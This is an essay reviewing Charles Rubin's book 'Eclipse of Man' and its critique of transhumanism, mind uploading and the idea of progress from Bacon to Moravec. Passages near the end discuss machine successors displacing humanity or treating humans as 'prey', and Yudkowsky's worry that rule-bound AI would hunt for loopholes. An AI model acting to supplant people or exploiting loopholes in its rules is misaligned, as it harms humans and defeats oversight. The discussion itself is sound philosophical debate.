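# Charles Rubin's "Eclipse of Man" and its case against replacing humanity

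## The book, its author and the people it argues against

*Eclipse of Man: Human Extinction and the Meaning of Progress* (2014) is a book by the American political scientist Charles T. Rubin about transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to change human beings so deeply that they may stop being human. Rubin argues that transhumanists have turned the modern ambition to improve human life into an ambition to end it. He thinks intelligence, pleasure and power are good in the lives of limited, embodied creatures, but can become meaningless or destructive once those creatures are gone. He wants people to keep improving their lives while accepting that they will stay limited, mortal and fallible, an attitude he calls modesty.

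Rubin is a political philosopher who took his doctorate at Boston College in 1983 and joined Duquesne University, a Catholic university in Pittsburgh, in 1987. He is a contributing editor of *The New Atlantis*, a journal about the moral and political side of science and technology, and *Eclipse of Man* came out in the journal's book series with Encounter Books. His earlier book *The Green Crusade* questioned the science behind environmentalist writers such as Rachel Carson. He approaches the futurists as a political philosopher, asking what sort of life they think is good and spending little time on whether their machines would work.

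### How the book grew

Rubin developed the book's argument over more than a decade. He began with *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), in the first issue of The New Atlantis, which introduced the word "extinctionist" for someone who thinks the replacement of biological humanity is both coming and good. In *The Rhetoric of Extinction* (2006), he described how advocates promote the idea. They start with sick and disabled people whom nobody would refuse to help, then offer the same devices to the healthy and leave any remaining questions to individual choice. His book chapter *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2008) argued that the movement's own manifestos offer choice and diversity in place of an account of the good life.

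Rubin and Ari N. Schulman founded the journal's blog, Futurisms, which was running by 2009. There Rubin could answer transhumanists as they wrote, including those who called him an enemy of progress. First Things reported in *Critiquing the Project to Reengineer Humanity* that the founders took on a fringe group because its members "are not unconnected to the central aims of the modern scientific project." Rubin had already given a conference paper in 1996 on first contact with extraterrestrials, a subject that fills much of the book's second chapter.

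The finished book has an introduction and five chapters:

1. "The Future in the Past" follows the idea of progress from the Enlightenment philosopher Condorcet to the British scientists J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal.
2. "Discovering Inhumanity" looks at the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and at what people hope to gain from meeting beings superior to themselves.
3. "Enabling Inhumanity" is about nanotechnology, the building of machines at molecular scale, as Eric Drexler promoted it in *Engines of Creation* and as Neal Stephenson imagined it in his novel *The Diamond Age*.
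4. "Perfecting Inhumanity" reaches the transhumanists of Rubin's own day.
5. "The Real Meaning of Progress" sets out his alternative by way of three representations of the fall of Icarus, chiefly Pieter Bruegel's painting.

Rubin closely reads a small number of texts, many of them novels, and works through what each author assumes about human beings and where those assumptions lead. He also uses short stories of his own as prologues to chapters. Nathaniel Comfort (2016) reports in *Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man* that Rubin does this because he thinks great fiction often conveys moral complexity better than exposition does. Comfort, a historian, thought the stories had too little character or plot to carry moral weight. He also complained that plot summary took up "a good third" of the book, and accused Rubin of cherry-picking works without showing that they were representative of anything.

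Rubin replied in The New Atlantis that plot summary of the fictional works took up 9 of 215 pages, about 4 percent, and that the rest of what Comfort had taken for summary was analysis. This answers the complaint about the amount of summary. It does less to address the worry about selection, because a careful reading of Bernal shows what Bernal thought but not how many later transhumanists agree with him. Rubin had been more careful on this point in the 2008 chapter, where he explained that he was using the World Transhumanist Association's *Transhumanist FAQ* and the Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy* because the movement presented itself to the public, and hoped to win adherents, through documents of that kind.

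### The opponents in their own terms

Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom (2008) described two camps in their introduction to the collection *Human Enhancement*. Transhumanists want a wide range of enhancements, and want people to be free to use them to transform themselves quite radically. Bioconservatives hold that we should not substantially alter human biology or the human condition. Rubin belongs with the bioconservatives. The people he argues against don't all want the same thing.

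**Hans Moravec**, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, is the most open about humanity giving way to robots. He bases his forecast on comparing machines with animals. *The Age of Robots* (1993) put industrial machinery without computers at the level of single-celled organisms and the best computer-controlled robots of the day at the level of simple invertebrates. He expected a thousandfold growth in computer power over the decade to give robots reptile-like senses and movement. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted that the next half century would produce robots that learn as mammals do. He called such machines our "mind children", also the title of his 1988 book, because they would descend from human culture rather than human bodies. He expected them to treat us as parents.

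Humans could also join them. Moravec thinks a person is the pattern of processes in the head and body, and that the material carrying the pattern doesn't matter: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." People already keep their sense of identity through decades of bodily change, so on this view moving into a machine is a larger change of the same kind. In practice, this would mean mind uploading, or copying the structure of a brain into a computer so that the copy thinks as the person did. Moravec hopes minds freed in this way will spread outward from the sun and turn lifeless matter into thought.

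**Ray Kurzweil**, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, expects people to merge with machines more than to be succeeded by them. According to Rubin's 2003 essay, he and Moravec both reason that computing power grows at an accelerating rate while its price falls. They see the brain as a very complicated electrochemical machine that obeys the laws of physics, so in principle people can understand and duplicate everything it does. They argue that once a computer responds as a human would, we have the same evidence that it is conscious as we have for other people. They also expect better brain scanning to allow engineers to copy particular minds. Kurzweil sees people living in ever closer contact with machine intelligence until "we will be software". He thinks going beyond our limits defines us as a species, which would make the merger an expression of human nature.

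**David Pearce**, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, starts his argument from suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the 1998 manifesto that Rubin quotes at length, he called nature "barbarous and futile beyond belief". War, famine and infanticide are natural, he argues, so being natural doesn't make something good. He regards happiness and misery as states of the brain. If chemistry and genetics can give people brains that are always happy, then on his utilitarian view we have a duty to use them, for ourselves and for every other animal that can suffer. Mark Blitz, reviewing the book for the Claremont Review of Books (2015), highlights Pearce's forecast that the biological basis of suffering will be gone within about a thousand years. Pearce concedes that accounts like his come across as cold and "Brave New Worldish", but answers that the changes he proposes would prevent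 suffering on a scale no single mind can comprehend.

**Nick Bostrom**, then a philosopher at Oxford, makes a more guarded case. A posthuman is a being that is descended from humans or made by them, but whose abilities and nature are no longer human. In an essay printed directly before Rubin's 2008 chapter in the same volume, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very worthwhile and that it could be very good for human beings to become posthuman. In the essay's epigraph, the philosopher Berkeley supposes that anyone who had been an angel for an hour would loathe returning even to the brightest throne on earth. The idea is that there may be goods we can't appreciate with the minds we have.

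In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom also distinguishes being human from being humane. He writes that compassion, humour, curiosity and the wish to be better are worth keeping, but that preserving humanness as such "would idolize the bad along with the good." He also takes the dangers seriously, and asks anyone building a superintelligence to make friendliness to humans its top goal and to show beforehand that switching it on is safer than the alternatives.

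**Max More**, a founder of the Extropian branch of transhumanism, cares most about individual choice. His *Principles of Extropy* calls for perpetual progress in body, mind and character, and for each person to be free to choose how to change "or to stay the same". More wants an open society and rejects designs for a perfect one. People would form whatever institutions they prefer and could try ideas that others find foolish, provided everyone involved consents.

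### What "extinction" covers

Rubin uses the word for several different events and rarely distinguishes them. The 2003 essay combines two of them when it says that humans will disappear through "some combination" of making themselves into machines and losing to machines in evolutionary competition. The book's argument is easier to judge when the meanings are separated.

People might turn themselves into something else without anyone dying early. Individuals accept an implant, then a genetic change, then perhaps an upload, and at some point no human beings are left. A transhumanist can say that no one was lost, since everyone who changed still exists in a better form. That reply depends on the person surviving the change, which Rubin doubts.

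People might instead lose a competition. The evolutionary biologist Gregory Paul and the AI expert Earl Cox, whom Rubin quotes at the start of his essay, expect our niche to be "crowded out by a better and more competitive organism." This could happen without anyone choosing or even wanting it. Some humans might survive in what Rubin calls zoo-like or reservation settings. Pattern identity is no comfort in this case, because the people who are displaced would not have become the organisms that displace them.

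Someone might also replace people on purpose. The builders of a machine successor, an artificial mind that takes humanity's place, might decide that it deserves the world more than we do. Paul and Cox supply a motive: "First we suffer, then we die. This is the great human dilemma." Or the successors might decide for themselves. Rubin cites the first version of the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which concedes that posthumans without human-friendly laws or a suitable moral code might act in ways that wiped humans out. He adds that they could do so kindly. Arthur C. Clarke said that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, and Rubin's corollary is that sufficiently advanced benevolence is indistinguishable from malevolence. His example takes up Pearce's view that suffering should be sought out and ended anywhere in the cosmos. A fleet of alien ships arrives at Earth to make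 all sentient life happy, and its promise to rebuild human psychology alarms people.

The label "extinctionist" fits Moravec, Paul and Cox, who foresee humanity's displacement and welcome it. It fits Bostrom and More much less well. More asks only that people have permission to change. Bostrom comes closest when he writes that we may favour future people being posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile than human ones, but that preference concerns who comes into existence and doesn't require removing anybody. Rubin qualifies the charge in a passage of the book excerpted by The New Atlantis, where he calls transhumanists "*de facto* advocates of human extinction" because, he says, they can hardly imagine why a rational person with the choice would stay human. This charge is about where their views lead, so it needs an argument that many free choices would result in the disappearance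 of humans.

### Why Rubin doesn't say it can't be done

Rubin chooses not to rest his answer to Moravec on the claim that uploading will never work, though he thinks nearly every element of the story is open to dispute, from the nature of consciousness to the future of Moore's Law, the long-run trend of cheaper and denser computer chips. In 2003 he wrote that relying on impossibility means betting that we know the limits of human ingenuity, which we can't know in advance. In a summary on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist organisation, a reader on the other side notes that Rubin avoids attacking the futurists over what is possible and instead disputes the claim that their future is necessary or desirable.

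He also has practical reasons. Armies, companies and hospitals will pay for many of the same advances without intending to end humanity, and people already accept artificial parts when natural ones fail. *Rebooting Human Nature*, Law & Liberty's review, gives two of the book's examples: tiny machines that destroy cancer cells, and devices in a sniper's eye adapted from a treatment for macular degeneration. Someone could sensibly approve of both. Rubin worries that the grand vision of replacing humanity will be available to "influence, rationalize, and justify" such decisions, which it can do even if the world it describes never arrives.

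Comfort would have preferred Rubin to argue that biology keeps turning out to be more complicated than biologists believed. If we tried to direct our own evolution, Comfort wrote, "we would almost surely muck it up." Rubin answered that this was beside the point, because people can overrate their powers and still be gaining power, and someone has to decide what to do with it.

I think Rubin has the better of that exchange, at least as a matter of strategy.

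Rubin's objection does not depend on the technology being impossible, so he does not have to revise it with every advance in computing. He does have to answer his opponents on the assumption that everything works, with uploads that run, enhanced people who live longer, and machines as capable as Moravec hoped. He grants that engineers may one day copy a brain, but not that the copy would be the person or that a world of such copies would be better than this one.

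## How Rubin says the hope of progress became a hope of extinction

Rubin accepts for the sake of argument that the machines might work, so he has to explain why anyone would want them to replace us. In his account, Enlightenment thinkers hoped for a steadily better human life, Malthus and Darwin made that hope look naive, and later writers kept the hope alive by deciding that the future didn't have to include human beings.

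### From Bacon to Darwin

In a passage from the book's introduction printed by The New Atlantis, Rubin says that the ancient world treated misery as a fact of life that people had to accept. He says Francis Bacon and René Descartes, two founders of modern scientific thought, did much to change this. People began to see poverty, illness and even death as problems for human ingenuity to solve. Bacon called the aim "the relief of man's estate", meaning better conditions of human life. Rubin does not object to this aim, and says it has let more people live longer, wealthier and healthier lives than ever before. He is puzzled by how the wish to help people turned into a wish for human extinction.

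Rubin partly explained this change in a 2003 essay. He connected Descartes's doctrine that mind and body are distinct with the later idea of moving minds out of bodies. But he admitted that Bacon's ideas were still some way from the elimination of humanity. He thought an "evolutionary faith" had led people from one to the other by making them more loyal to an imagined future than to an imperfect present.

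The optimism in Rubin's history comes from Condorcet, who expected human improvement to continue without any fixed limit. The historian Robert M. Young, in an essay on the site Psychoanalysis and Psychotherapy, describes Condorcet and the English radical William Godwin as looking forward to a complete absence of struggle and illness among men. Rubin's history is conventional up to this point. Bury's *The Idea of Progress* (1920) also has chapters on Bacon, Cartesianism and Condorcet.

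Thomas Malthus replied to Condorcet and Godwin in 1798, arguing that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production grows at best by a fixed amount in each period. If the two started out equal, the ratio of population to food after 225 years would be 512 to 10. Hunger and disease would limit the population long before then, so the struggle that Condorcet hoped to abolish would return whenever life improved. Darwin then used that struggle to explain how species change. Organisms compete for limited resources, the better suited leave more offspring, and species change or die out. On this account, humanity is one passing form among many, and later forms are not necessarily better.

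Rubin thinks people who still wanted to believe in progress managed it by giving up the assumption that humans must be the ones who benefit. Creatures that don't need farmland could escape Malthus's limit. If species die out anyway, we might at least design the next one. In another extract from the book, published in The New Atlantis, Rubin writes that transhumanists "reconcile and assimilate these ideas by advocating the end of humanity." He calls their position nihilistic because they accept that nature has no purposes and they reject religion. That leaves them with only the norms that societies invent, and nobody can say what norms a posthuman society would invent.

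A reader of the blog disagreed. He thought transhumanists do find purposes in nature, because they had made evolution into a "mother-goddess" who commands us to grow and get smarter. Rubin replied that he was less sure than the reader that the universe is a moral void, but he didn't show that the reader had misdescribed transhumanists. The reader's account fits better with Rubin's own earlier phrase about evolutionary faith. If it is right, transhumanists do have greater intelligence as a standard of progress, and the argument should be about whether that standard is good.

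### Reade, Fedorov, Flammarion and Haldane

William Winwood Reade's *The Martyrdom of Man* appeared in 1872, the year after Darwin's *The Descent of Man*. In the extracts in First Things' *Early Transhumanism*, Reade writes that our bodies "belong to the lower animals" and that our minds have already outgrown them. He predicts that science will one day transform our bodies by means we couldn't understand even if someone explained them. He then asks the "pure and radiant beings who shall succeed us" to remember that they owe their happiness to the scientists of his day. Reade still measures progress by happiness, but the happiness is now that of our successors.

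Blitz's review also lists Fedorov and Flammarion among the figures Rubin discusses. Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian philosopher, wanted science to raise every past generation from the dead and settle them on other planets. Settling other planets would answer Malthus by giving a growing population more room. Camille Flammarion, a French astronomer, wrote fiction about the last ages of the Earth, which implied a limit to any progress confined to this planet.

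The biochemist J.B.S. Haldane removed the standard for objecting to such a future. Rubin examined his 1923 lecture *Daedalus* in *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* (2005). Haldane argued that a biological invention tends to begin as a perversion and end as a ritual. He suggested that drinking cow's milk was once a radical indecency. He described the next 150 years through an imagined essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate", who finds purple oceans and children grown outside the womb perfectly ordinary. If morals always adjust to new powers, our horror at a future practice is no evidence against it. Rubin objects that Haldane offers no evidence that drinking milk ever revolted anyone, and that moral opinions can change without all being equally well founded. Without a way to tell better opinions from worse ones, he says, "progress" just means that might makes right.

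Haldane's story "The Last Judgment" adds a motive for leaving humanity behind. It is set forty million years ahead, when people have stopped natural selection and live in contented equilibrium. Their use of tidal power draws the moon inward until it breaks up and destroys all life on Earth. Before that happens, a group sets out to restart evolution. After ten thousand years it has engineered an offshoot of humanity that is driven and unhappy, and can therefore survive on Venus. Rubin concludes that Haldane has replaced happiness with self-transcendence as the measure of progress, because in the story a happy species is stagnant.

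### Bernal's divided humanity

The Irish scientist J.D. Bernal worked the idea out most fully in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). McCray recounts in *Worldly Devils* (2015) that London's Daily Herald greeted the book with the headlines "NO MORE SEX!" and "MEN WITH EARS UNDER LUNGS". Bernal's title refers to three obstacles to progress: the physical world, the body, and the desires and confusions inside us. He thought people could overcome the first two together, by colonising space and mechanising their bodies. A being that had shed most of its body and needed much less oxygen and food would cope better in space than we would.

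The "devil" is harder, because people have to want all this. Bernal, who had been reading Freud, wondered whether science and art are only substitutes for frustrated animal desires. If so, a better psychology might satisfy those desires directly, and humanity would settle into what he called an "idyllic, Melanesian existence of eating, drinking, friendliness, love-making, dancing and singing". The phrase relies on a European stereotype of Pacific islanders. Alternatively, freedom from inner conflict might make people both more human and more intellectual, and they would go on to transform the universe and themselves. Bernal thought recent psychology favoured this second outcome.

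He also expected most people to hate the bodily changes, and admitted that he shared their distaste. Faster change would provoke more violent reactions, but also give more power to the people making the changes. He observed that the "mechanists" had won every time so far, but thought a severe crisis in industrial civilisation could still turn the public against machinery altogether.

Bernal then suggested that neither side would have to win, because the species might split, with the "humanizers" developing "a fully-balanced humanity" and the "mechanizers" "groping unsteadily beyond it". In his last chapter, he called his scheme more a transformation of humanity than a fulfilment of it, and virtually the creation of one or more new species. He gave it, or something like it, about an even chance. Comfort describes the result as a race of cyborg rulers controlling blissful, ignorant humans in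 a world engineered to protect them.

Bernal supports Rubin's history in one respect, since he says openly that he is describing something other than the fulfilment of humanity and treats a life of friendship, love and music as a dead end. He fits the rest of the history less well. His humanizers survive, so their split from the mechanizers is not an extinction. The chapter that introduces the split attributes it to people's desires, and shortage of resources plays no part. Bernal also doesn't claim that the mechanizers are right. He writes that each person must follow his own desires, "accepting that his opponent may be as right as ..."

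### Aliens, Overlords and molecular machines

Haldane and Bernal imagined beings superior to humans, and the astronomers who began listening for signals from space hoped to find some that already existed. According to Physics Today's *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, researchers generally date the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, to 1960, when Frank Drake used an 85-foot radio telescope in West Virginia. SETI researchers make an "assumption of mediocrity" and reason that anyone we hear from is almost certainly more advanced, because we have only just become able to communicate across space. Tough's *When SETI Succeeds* predicts that contact would probably do more good than any other event of the next thousand years. Rubin sees this as another case of people looking to superior beings for help with human problems.

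Comfort thought SETI a poor example. Its researchers don't propose to alter humanity, and thinking ourselves mediocre is a kind of modesty, which Rubin recommends. But Comfort misses a connection between SETI and the idea of replacing humanity. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar exploration, reports the astronomer Martin Rees's view that any intelligence out there is more likely to be artificial than biological, because other civilisations would probably have taken the path we are on. In that case, the aliens would be machines that succeeded another species. However, Rubin himself says that transhumanists reject the assumption of mediocrity and give man a special place in the scheme of things. So SETI may have made superior minds easier to imagine, but it can't be the source of transhumanists' view of humanity.

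Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) includes both aliens and humanity's successors. Jerry Salyer's *To Be, Or Not To Be (Human)*, a review for Catholic World Report, recounts how the alien Overlords end war and want, and how human parents years later begin to have superhuman children. The children merge into a single disembodied mind, and their transformation destroys the Earth. The adults stop having children and die off, some by suicide, according to charlesdee's review *Not a Stunt* (2011).

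Salyer says that Rubin finds virtues in Clarke's *Childhood's End*. C.S. Lewis did too, and in a comment printed with the novel he praised Clarke for seeing that some things have "a higher claim on humanity than its own 'survival'". Rubin's objection is clearest in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* (2023), where he calls the ending chilling. He takes from Kant the idea that progress requires people to work for ends they won't live to enjoy, which is bearable because their descendants will enjoy them. If there will be no descendants, he asks, why maintain institutions or have children? The adults in Clarke's novel lose their reason to go on before anything kills them. A transhumanist can answer that the merged children are descendants, in which case the adults still had a reason to go on.

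In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler again based the hope of progress on engineering. He expected nanotechnology to end disease, let people redesign their bodies as they chose, and produce great material plenty. Even that plenty would not finally answer Malthus, because population could still outgrow resources. One worry that Blitz collects from Rubin's authors is that an exponentially growing population might fail "to spread rapidly enough to obtain the resources we need."

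Rubin sets Drexler against Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* (1995), where the machines work but people are still selfish. In Comfort's summary, Stephenson pushes Drexler's idea of free choice to dark extremes, in a society that wrongly assumes better technology will improve it. The novel is a fair test of Drexler's ideas because it assumes his engineering works. Although a novel can't establish that things would turn out this way, it can show that abundance alone doesn't guarantee a good society. Rubin's line of thinkers ends with Moravec and Kurzweil.

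### The dispute over the choice of texts

Comfort supported his charge of cherry-picking by noting that Rubin admits some of these works are minor. Rubin's page count answered only the complaint about plot summary. His more important reply, in The New Atlantis, was that Comfort had ignored the theme connecting the texts. Rubin states on page 15 of the book that transhumanism grew out of the crisis that Malthus and Darwin caused for Enlightenment ideas of progress, and he returns to the point throughout.

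That is a serious omission in a review, and Comfort's opening example supports Rubin. It is the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who argued in 1963 that technology was changing the world faster than evolution could adapt us to it. He concluded that pollution and nuclear war required us to take control of our own genetics. "Man, unless he grows less 'human,' may destroy himself," he wrote. Lederberg, a Nobel-winning scientist whom Rubin hadn't picked, reasoned the way Rubin says people in this tradition do.

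Rubin can show only in places that the ideas passed from one writer to the next. Olaf Stapledon, for example, wrote *Last and First Men*, with its eighteen successive human species, very much under Haldane's influence. The review in Law & Liberty suggests that today's transhumanists may call their ideas new because they don't know their predecessors. If so, they can hardly have learned from them, and the ideas would be similar because people keep meeting the same difficulty. That would be enough for Rubin's purpose, but "genealogy", the word some of his admirers use, would be wrong.

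### Is it a departure, and does it need progress?

Salyer liked the book but thought Rubin had misplaced the break. The transhumanists he had met seemed to him "intellectually honest enough" to follow American liberalism to its conclusion. He quotes the conservative writer Michael Ledeen praising "creative destruction", and President Obama describing Americans as able to "remake ourselves as we choose". This is weak evidence, because both men were talking about society and neither proposed that people stop being human. The objection is still awkward for Rubin, who wants to keep Bacon's project and reject the transhumanists'. If ordinary liberal ideas about choosing one's own life also lead to transhumanism, he can't blame evolutionary faith alone.

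Rubin calls transhumanism an effort to save the idea of progress, but Philippe Verdoux, himself a transhumanist, argues in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009) that progress is an illusion. He cites evidence that human health declined after the invention of farming and, for most people, didn't recover until the twentieth century. He also cites Bostrom's list of 23 kinds of risk that could end intelligent life or permanently cripple its prospects. Before 1945 there were only one or two, and nearly all the new ones come from technology.

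Verdoux supports enhancement anyway, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that banning dangerous research would drive it underground, that a ban only on altering human beings would be just as hard to enforce, and that going back to hunting and gathering would mean mass starvation. He concludes that transhumanism is the least unsafe course left, and that cleverer posthumans might manage the dangers better than we can. He calls this position "rational capitulationism". Simon Young, another writer on transhumanism, told him that a pessimistic transhumanist was a contradiction in terms.

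It isn't one, so Rubin's definition is too narrow. But Verdoux supports another part of Rubin's diagnosis. Rubin also says that transhumanists threaten us with the old Malthusian catastrophe unless we transcend ourselves, and that threat is Verdoux's whole case. The case is weaker than it looks, because the number of risks is little evidence of how likely any of them is, and posthumans clever enough to manage the dangers might also create new ones.

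A doctrine's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Darwin took an idea from Malthus, but nobody judges natural selection by whether Malthus was right about food. Still, if transhumanism was an answer to Malthus and Darwin, it makes sense to ask whether the problems they raised require that answer. The threat of famine hasn't required it so far. Verdoux himself credits the Green Revolution, which changed crops rather than people, with averting famine, though he adds that it brought new problems. Nor does Darwin's point that species pass away give anyone a reason to hurry the process. Rubin compares extinction to individual death, which is certain but justifies neither suicide nor homicide. This reply doesn't answer Pearce, who would want to abolish suffering even on a planet with unlimited food and no competition.

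## Whether machine successors would be us, and whether their world would be better

Rubin can't answer Pearce with history alone, so he has to show something about the successors themselves. He made his main attempt in his 2003 essay for The New Atlantis. He doesn't number his steps there, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person's identity depends on the body, so an uploaded "I" would not be a continuation of the person who went in for the scan.
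2. Successors without human limits need not care about the things humans care about.
3. So people today can't judge that the successors' world would be better than ours, and the good things promised to "us" would have nobody to receive them.

### Would the upload be the same person?

Rubin calls Moravec's comparison of uploading with ordinary bodily change a vast overstatement. A man of 45 isn't quite the "I" he was at 16. He has less vigour, and his longings, duties and understanding of the world have changed too. Rubin thinks these changes are part of living in an ageing body.

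Uploading would change a person much more. An upload would think far faster, so time would feel different to it. It would never have to forget anything, and would have new senses and interests. Rubin's closest comparison is between an adult and the baby he once was. The adult remembers nothing of being that baby and has to take other people's word that a baby photograph shows him.

This comparison weakens Rubin's case. Almost everyone believes that they were once a baby, and nobody mourns the baby as dead. If an adult and an infant can be the same person despite having so little in common, a large change in memory and ability doesn't by itself end a person. Rubin could say that one living body connects the baby to the adult, and that uploading breaks this connection. That would be a better argument, but it wouldn't rely on the list of new powers.

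Rubin makes a stronger argument, about copies, in his 2008 chapter. In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom writes that it matters little whether your mind runs on a chip or in your skull, provided both are conscious. But he admits that if engineers made several copies of your mind, it would be puzzling which of them was you. Rubin points out that this question never comes up with human beings. All the copies would preserve the pattern equally well but would lead separate lives, so they can't all be one person. Bostrom says elsewhere that preserving personal identity "is not everything", which may be true, but if he relies on that, he can no longer assure you that you will survive.

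Bostrom also tried turning the objection on religious critics. Christians expect to be purified before they enter heaven, and a sceptic could doubt that the purified mind is still the same person. Rubin answers that in Christian theology purification makes the soul more fully itself. He adds that Bostrom has compared transhumanism to a doctrine people hold on faith. The comparison might embarrass a critic who believes in heaven and rejects uploading, but it gives someone who believes in neither no reason to accept uploading.

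The most damaging admission comes from Moravec himself, who describes uploading as only a "temporary defense" against the worst of personal death. Uploaded people would have to keep replacing parts of themselves to keep up with changing conditions and competitors. "We must die bit by bit", he writes, until each of us is a completely changed being and our present memories sit, at best, in a dusty archive. Rubin asks who "we" are in these sentences. That is a good question even if Moravec is right that preserving a person's pattern preserves the person, because the pattern is eventually lost too. Uploading would not make anyone immortal, but someone who would otherwise have died at 80 might live for centuries as recognisably the same person before that happened.

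### The lemur and the fleet

Rubin uses a large-eyed lemur among our distant ancestors to show how little we could know about our successors. The lemur couldn't have imagined a good human life, and if placed in our world it would react with a wild animal's fear and confusion. Rubin thinks we probably share far more with the lemur than machine successors would with us.

But a lemur can't think about ways of life, whereas people can compare their own with others and ask what a different kind of mind might want. The lemur's fear is also no evidence about whether human life is good, and by the same reasoning, our fear of a machine world would be no evidence about whether that world is bad. The comparison should make everyone, including Rubin, less confident about such a world.

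Rubin has better reasons for expecting the successors' values to differ from ours. Bostrom hoped to keep what is humane about us without keeping humanity. Rubin replies in the 2008 chapter that we value compassion because we have separate bodies that can suffer, and that we admire the wish to be better because becoming better is hard. In the 2003 essay he had also argued that the desires that make machine life attractive, such as the desire for perfect health, come from limits that machines wouldn't have. Moravec's successors might be able to resurrect dead humans, but they might have neither the love nor the curiosity that could lead us to do it.

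Rubin considers whether something human would persist in the machines, as some people think a "reptilian brain" persists in us. He answers that biological evolution keeps old parts because it builds haphazardly, while self-designing minds would choose what to keep. This answer isn't decisive, because a mind choosing among its values has to use the values it already has. Machines that began by caring about people would therefore have a reason to go on caring.

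In a passage of the book that Mark Blitz quotes in the Claremont Review of Books, Rubin expects flawed creators to pass on their "limits and imperfections" to whatever they make. This fits badly with the picture of alien minds, since it would make the successors more like us than the lemur comparison suggests. They might inherit our quarrels without our compassion, but Rubin would need to explain why.

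The fleet that arrives to make all sentient life happy raises the question of whether people would recognise a benefit. In Rubin's everyday example, he refuses money to a beggar who would spend it on drugs and believes he is doing the right thing, but the beggar may disagree. Pearce would attribute people's alarm at the fleet to Darwinian evolution, which never selected for happy brains. He expects happy future beings to see our psychology as a tragic illness. But their gratitude would be weak evidence that the fleet had helped them, because the fleet would have produced it.

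The story of the fleet is less useful for showing that advanced beings have unknowable values, since everyone in it understands what the visitors want. People are alarmed because the visitors mean to rebuild them whether they agree or not. A fleet that made its offer and waited for volunteers would be much less frightening.

### Whether anyone could judge the successors

Bostrom thinks people could learn about posthuman values gradually. According to Rubin, Bostrom suggests that we may already hold some of these values but only partly understand them, and that people could discover others by trying modest enhancements. Rubin replies that Bostrom goes further than this, because he also wants to reach "hitherto inaccessible realms of value". If a posthuman life is worthwhile only by standards that nobody can grasp yet, then preferring it now is a matter of faith.

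That criticism is fair to the later stages of Bostrom's programme but not to the early ones. Someone with an improved memory could describe it to friends who hadn't changed, and they could make up their own minds. This gets harder as the changes accumulate, because earlier steps will have altered the people who judge the next one, and they may approve of something that the first volunteers would have hated. Gradual exploration can teach people something as long as the explorers can still explain themselves to those who stayed behind, and it works better if the explorers can also go back.

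Blitz objects more directly that the goods themselves can't change, although our appreciation of them may. We now want truth, beauty and virtue, and he asks what other goods there could be. Nobody today would argue against more intelligence, talent or health as means to these goods, so he asks why anyone would object to our successors having more of each. He adds that in any society honesty would still differ from lying, and there would be only so many houses on beautiful beaches.

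If Blitz is right, people have a standard for judging a machine world, and Rubin is wrong to treat such a world as beyond our judgment. Rubin's position is awkward because he criticised Haldane for having no way to tell better moral opinions from worse ones. If some moral opinions are better founded than others, it's hard to see why that would change when machines held them. His best reply is that virtues such as courage and charity may be inseparable from human finitude. It isn't obvious what courage would mean for a being with a backup copy. Truth seems easier to carry over to machines than virtue. Even with a standard, people wouldn't know whether the successors would meet it, as Blitz accepts when he says that nothing about the good outcome he describes is guaranteed.

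Michael Palmer (2016), a school technology director who reviewed the book for the social studies journal The Councilor, thought Rubin had confused extinction with evolution. He wrote that people who settled other planets would divide the species without ending it. He also thought Rubin placed humanity above the universe, when we are made of the same atoms as the rest of it and must change as it does.

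Palmer is right about the settlers and that Rubin uses "extinction" loosely. But calling a change "evolution" doesn't show that anyone survives it or is better off. The word also doesn't fit Moravec's robots, which wouldn't be our biological descendants. The point about atoms would apply equally to an asteroid that killed everyone, which would also be part of the universe.

### Evolution, parenthood and friendly machines

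Some of the people Rubin opposes say that evolution requires our replacement. As Rubin reconstructs their argument, humans have evolved an ability to guide evolution, which won't save them but will prepare the way for the machines that outcompete them. Rubin finds it odd to ask a species to help its competitor, and thinks the machines should at least have to prove their superiority first. He mentions Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants take the idea of machine evolution seriously and respond by destroying most of their machines.

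Rubin also asks why we would develop a capacity that has no benefit for us. That is a bad question to ask about evolution, which has no foresight and can leave a species with abilities that later ruin it. His main point, that a forecast of extinction is no reason to hurry it, doesn't depend on the answer. Machines that were certain to replace us wouldn't need our help, and if the outcome is uncertain, nobody can justify helping them by calling it inevitable.

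Moravec hopes the winners will treat us as parents, but Rubin thinks they might be more likely to see a defeated competitor as "prey". Human beings developed moral restraints that suit their own biology, and minds with a different nature might not find them compelling. Rubin notes that even Kurzweil expects software beings to spend about half their computing power on security, so Kurzweil evidently doesn't foresee a peaceful society. Blitz is more hopeful and sees no reason why machbine successors shouldn't replace us as younger generations already replace older ones, with a mixture of respect and irritation. But human children grow up dependent on their parents and share their nature, and Blitz doesn't say what would take the place of those ties for machines.

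Engineers might try to build this respect into the machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed this in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He wanted machines with a benevolent will, because he thought a machine that only obeyed rules would look for loopholes. His machines would do what people asked as long as it hurt nobody else, and they would learn what counts as friendly by asking their programmers about particular cases. Yudkowsky didn't expect them to have human motives, and he thought it silly to imagine robots rebelling out of resentment, which humans acquired through millions of years of tribal politics.

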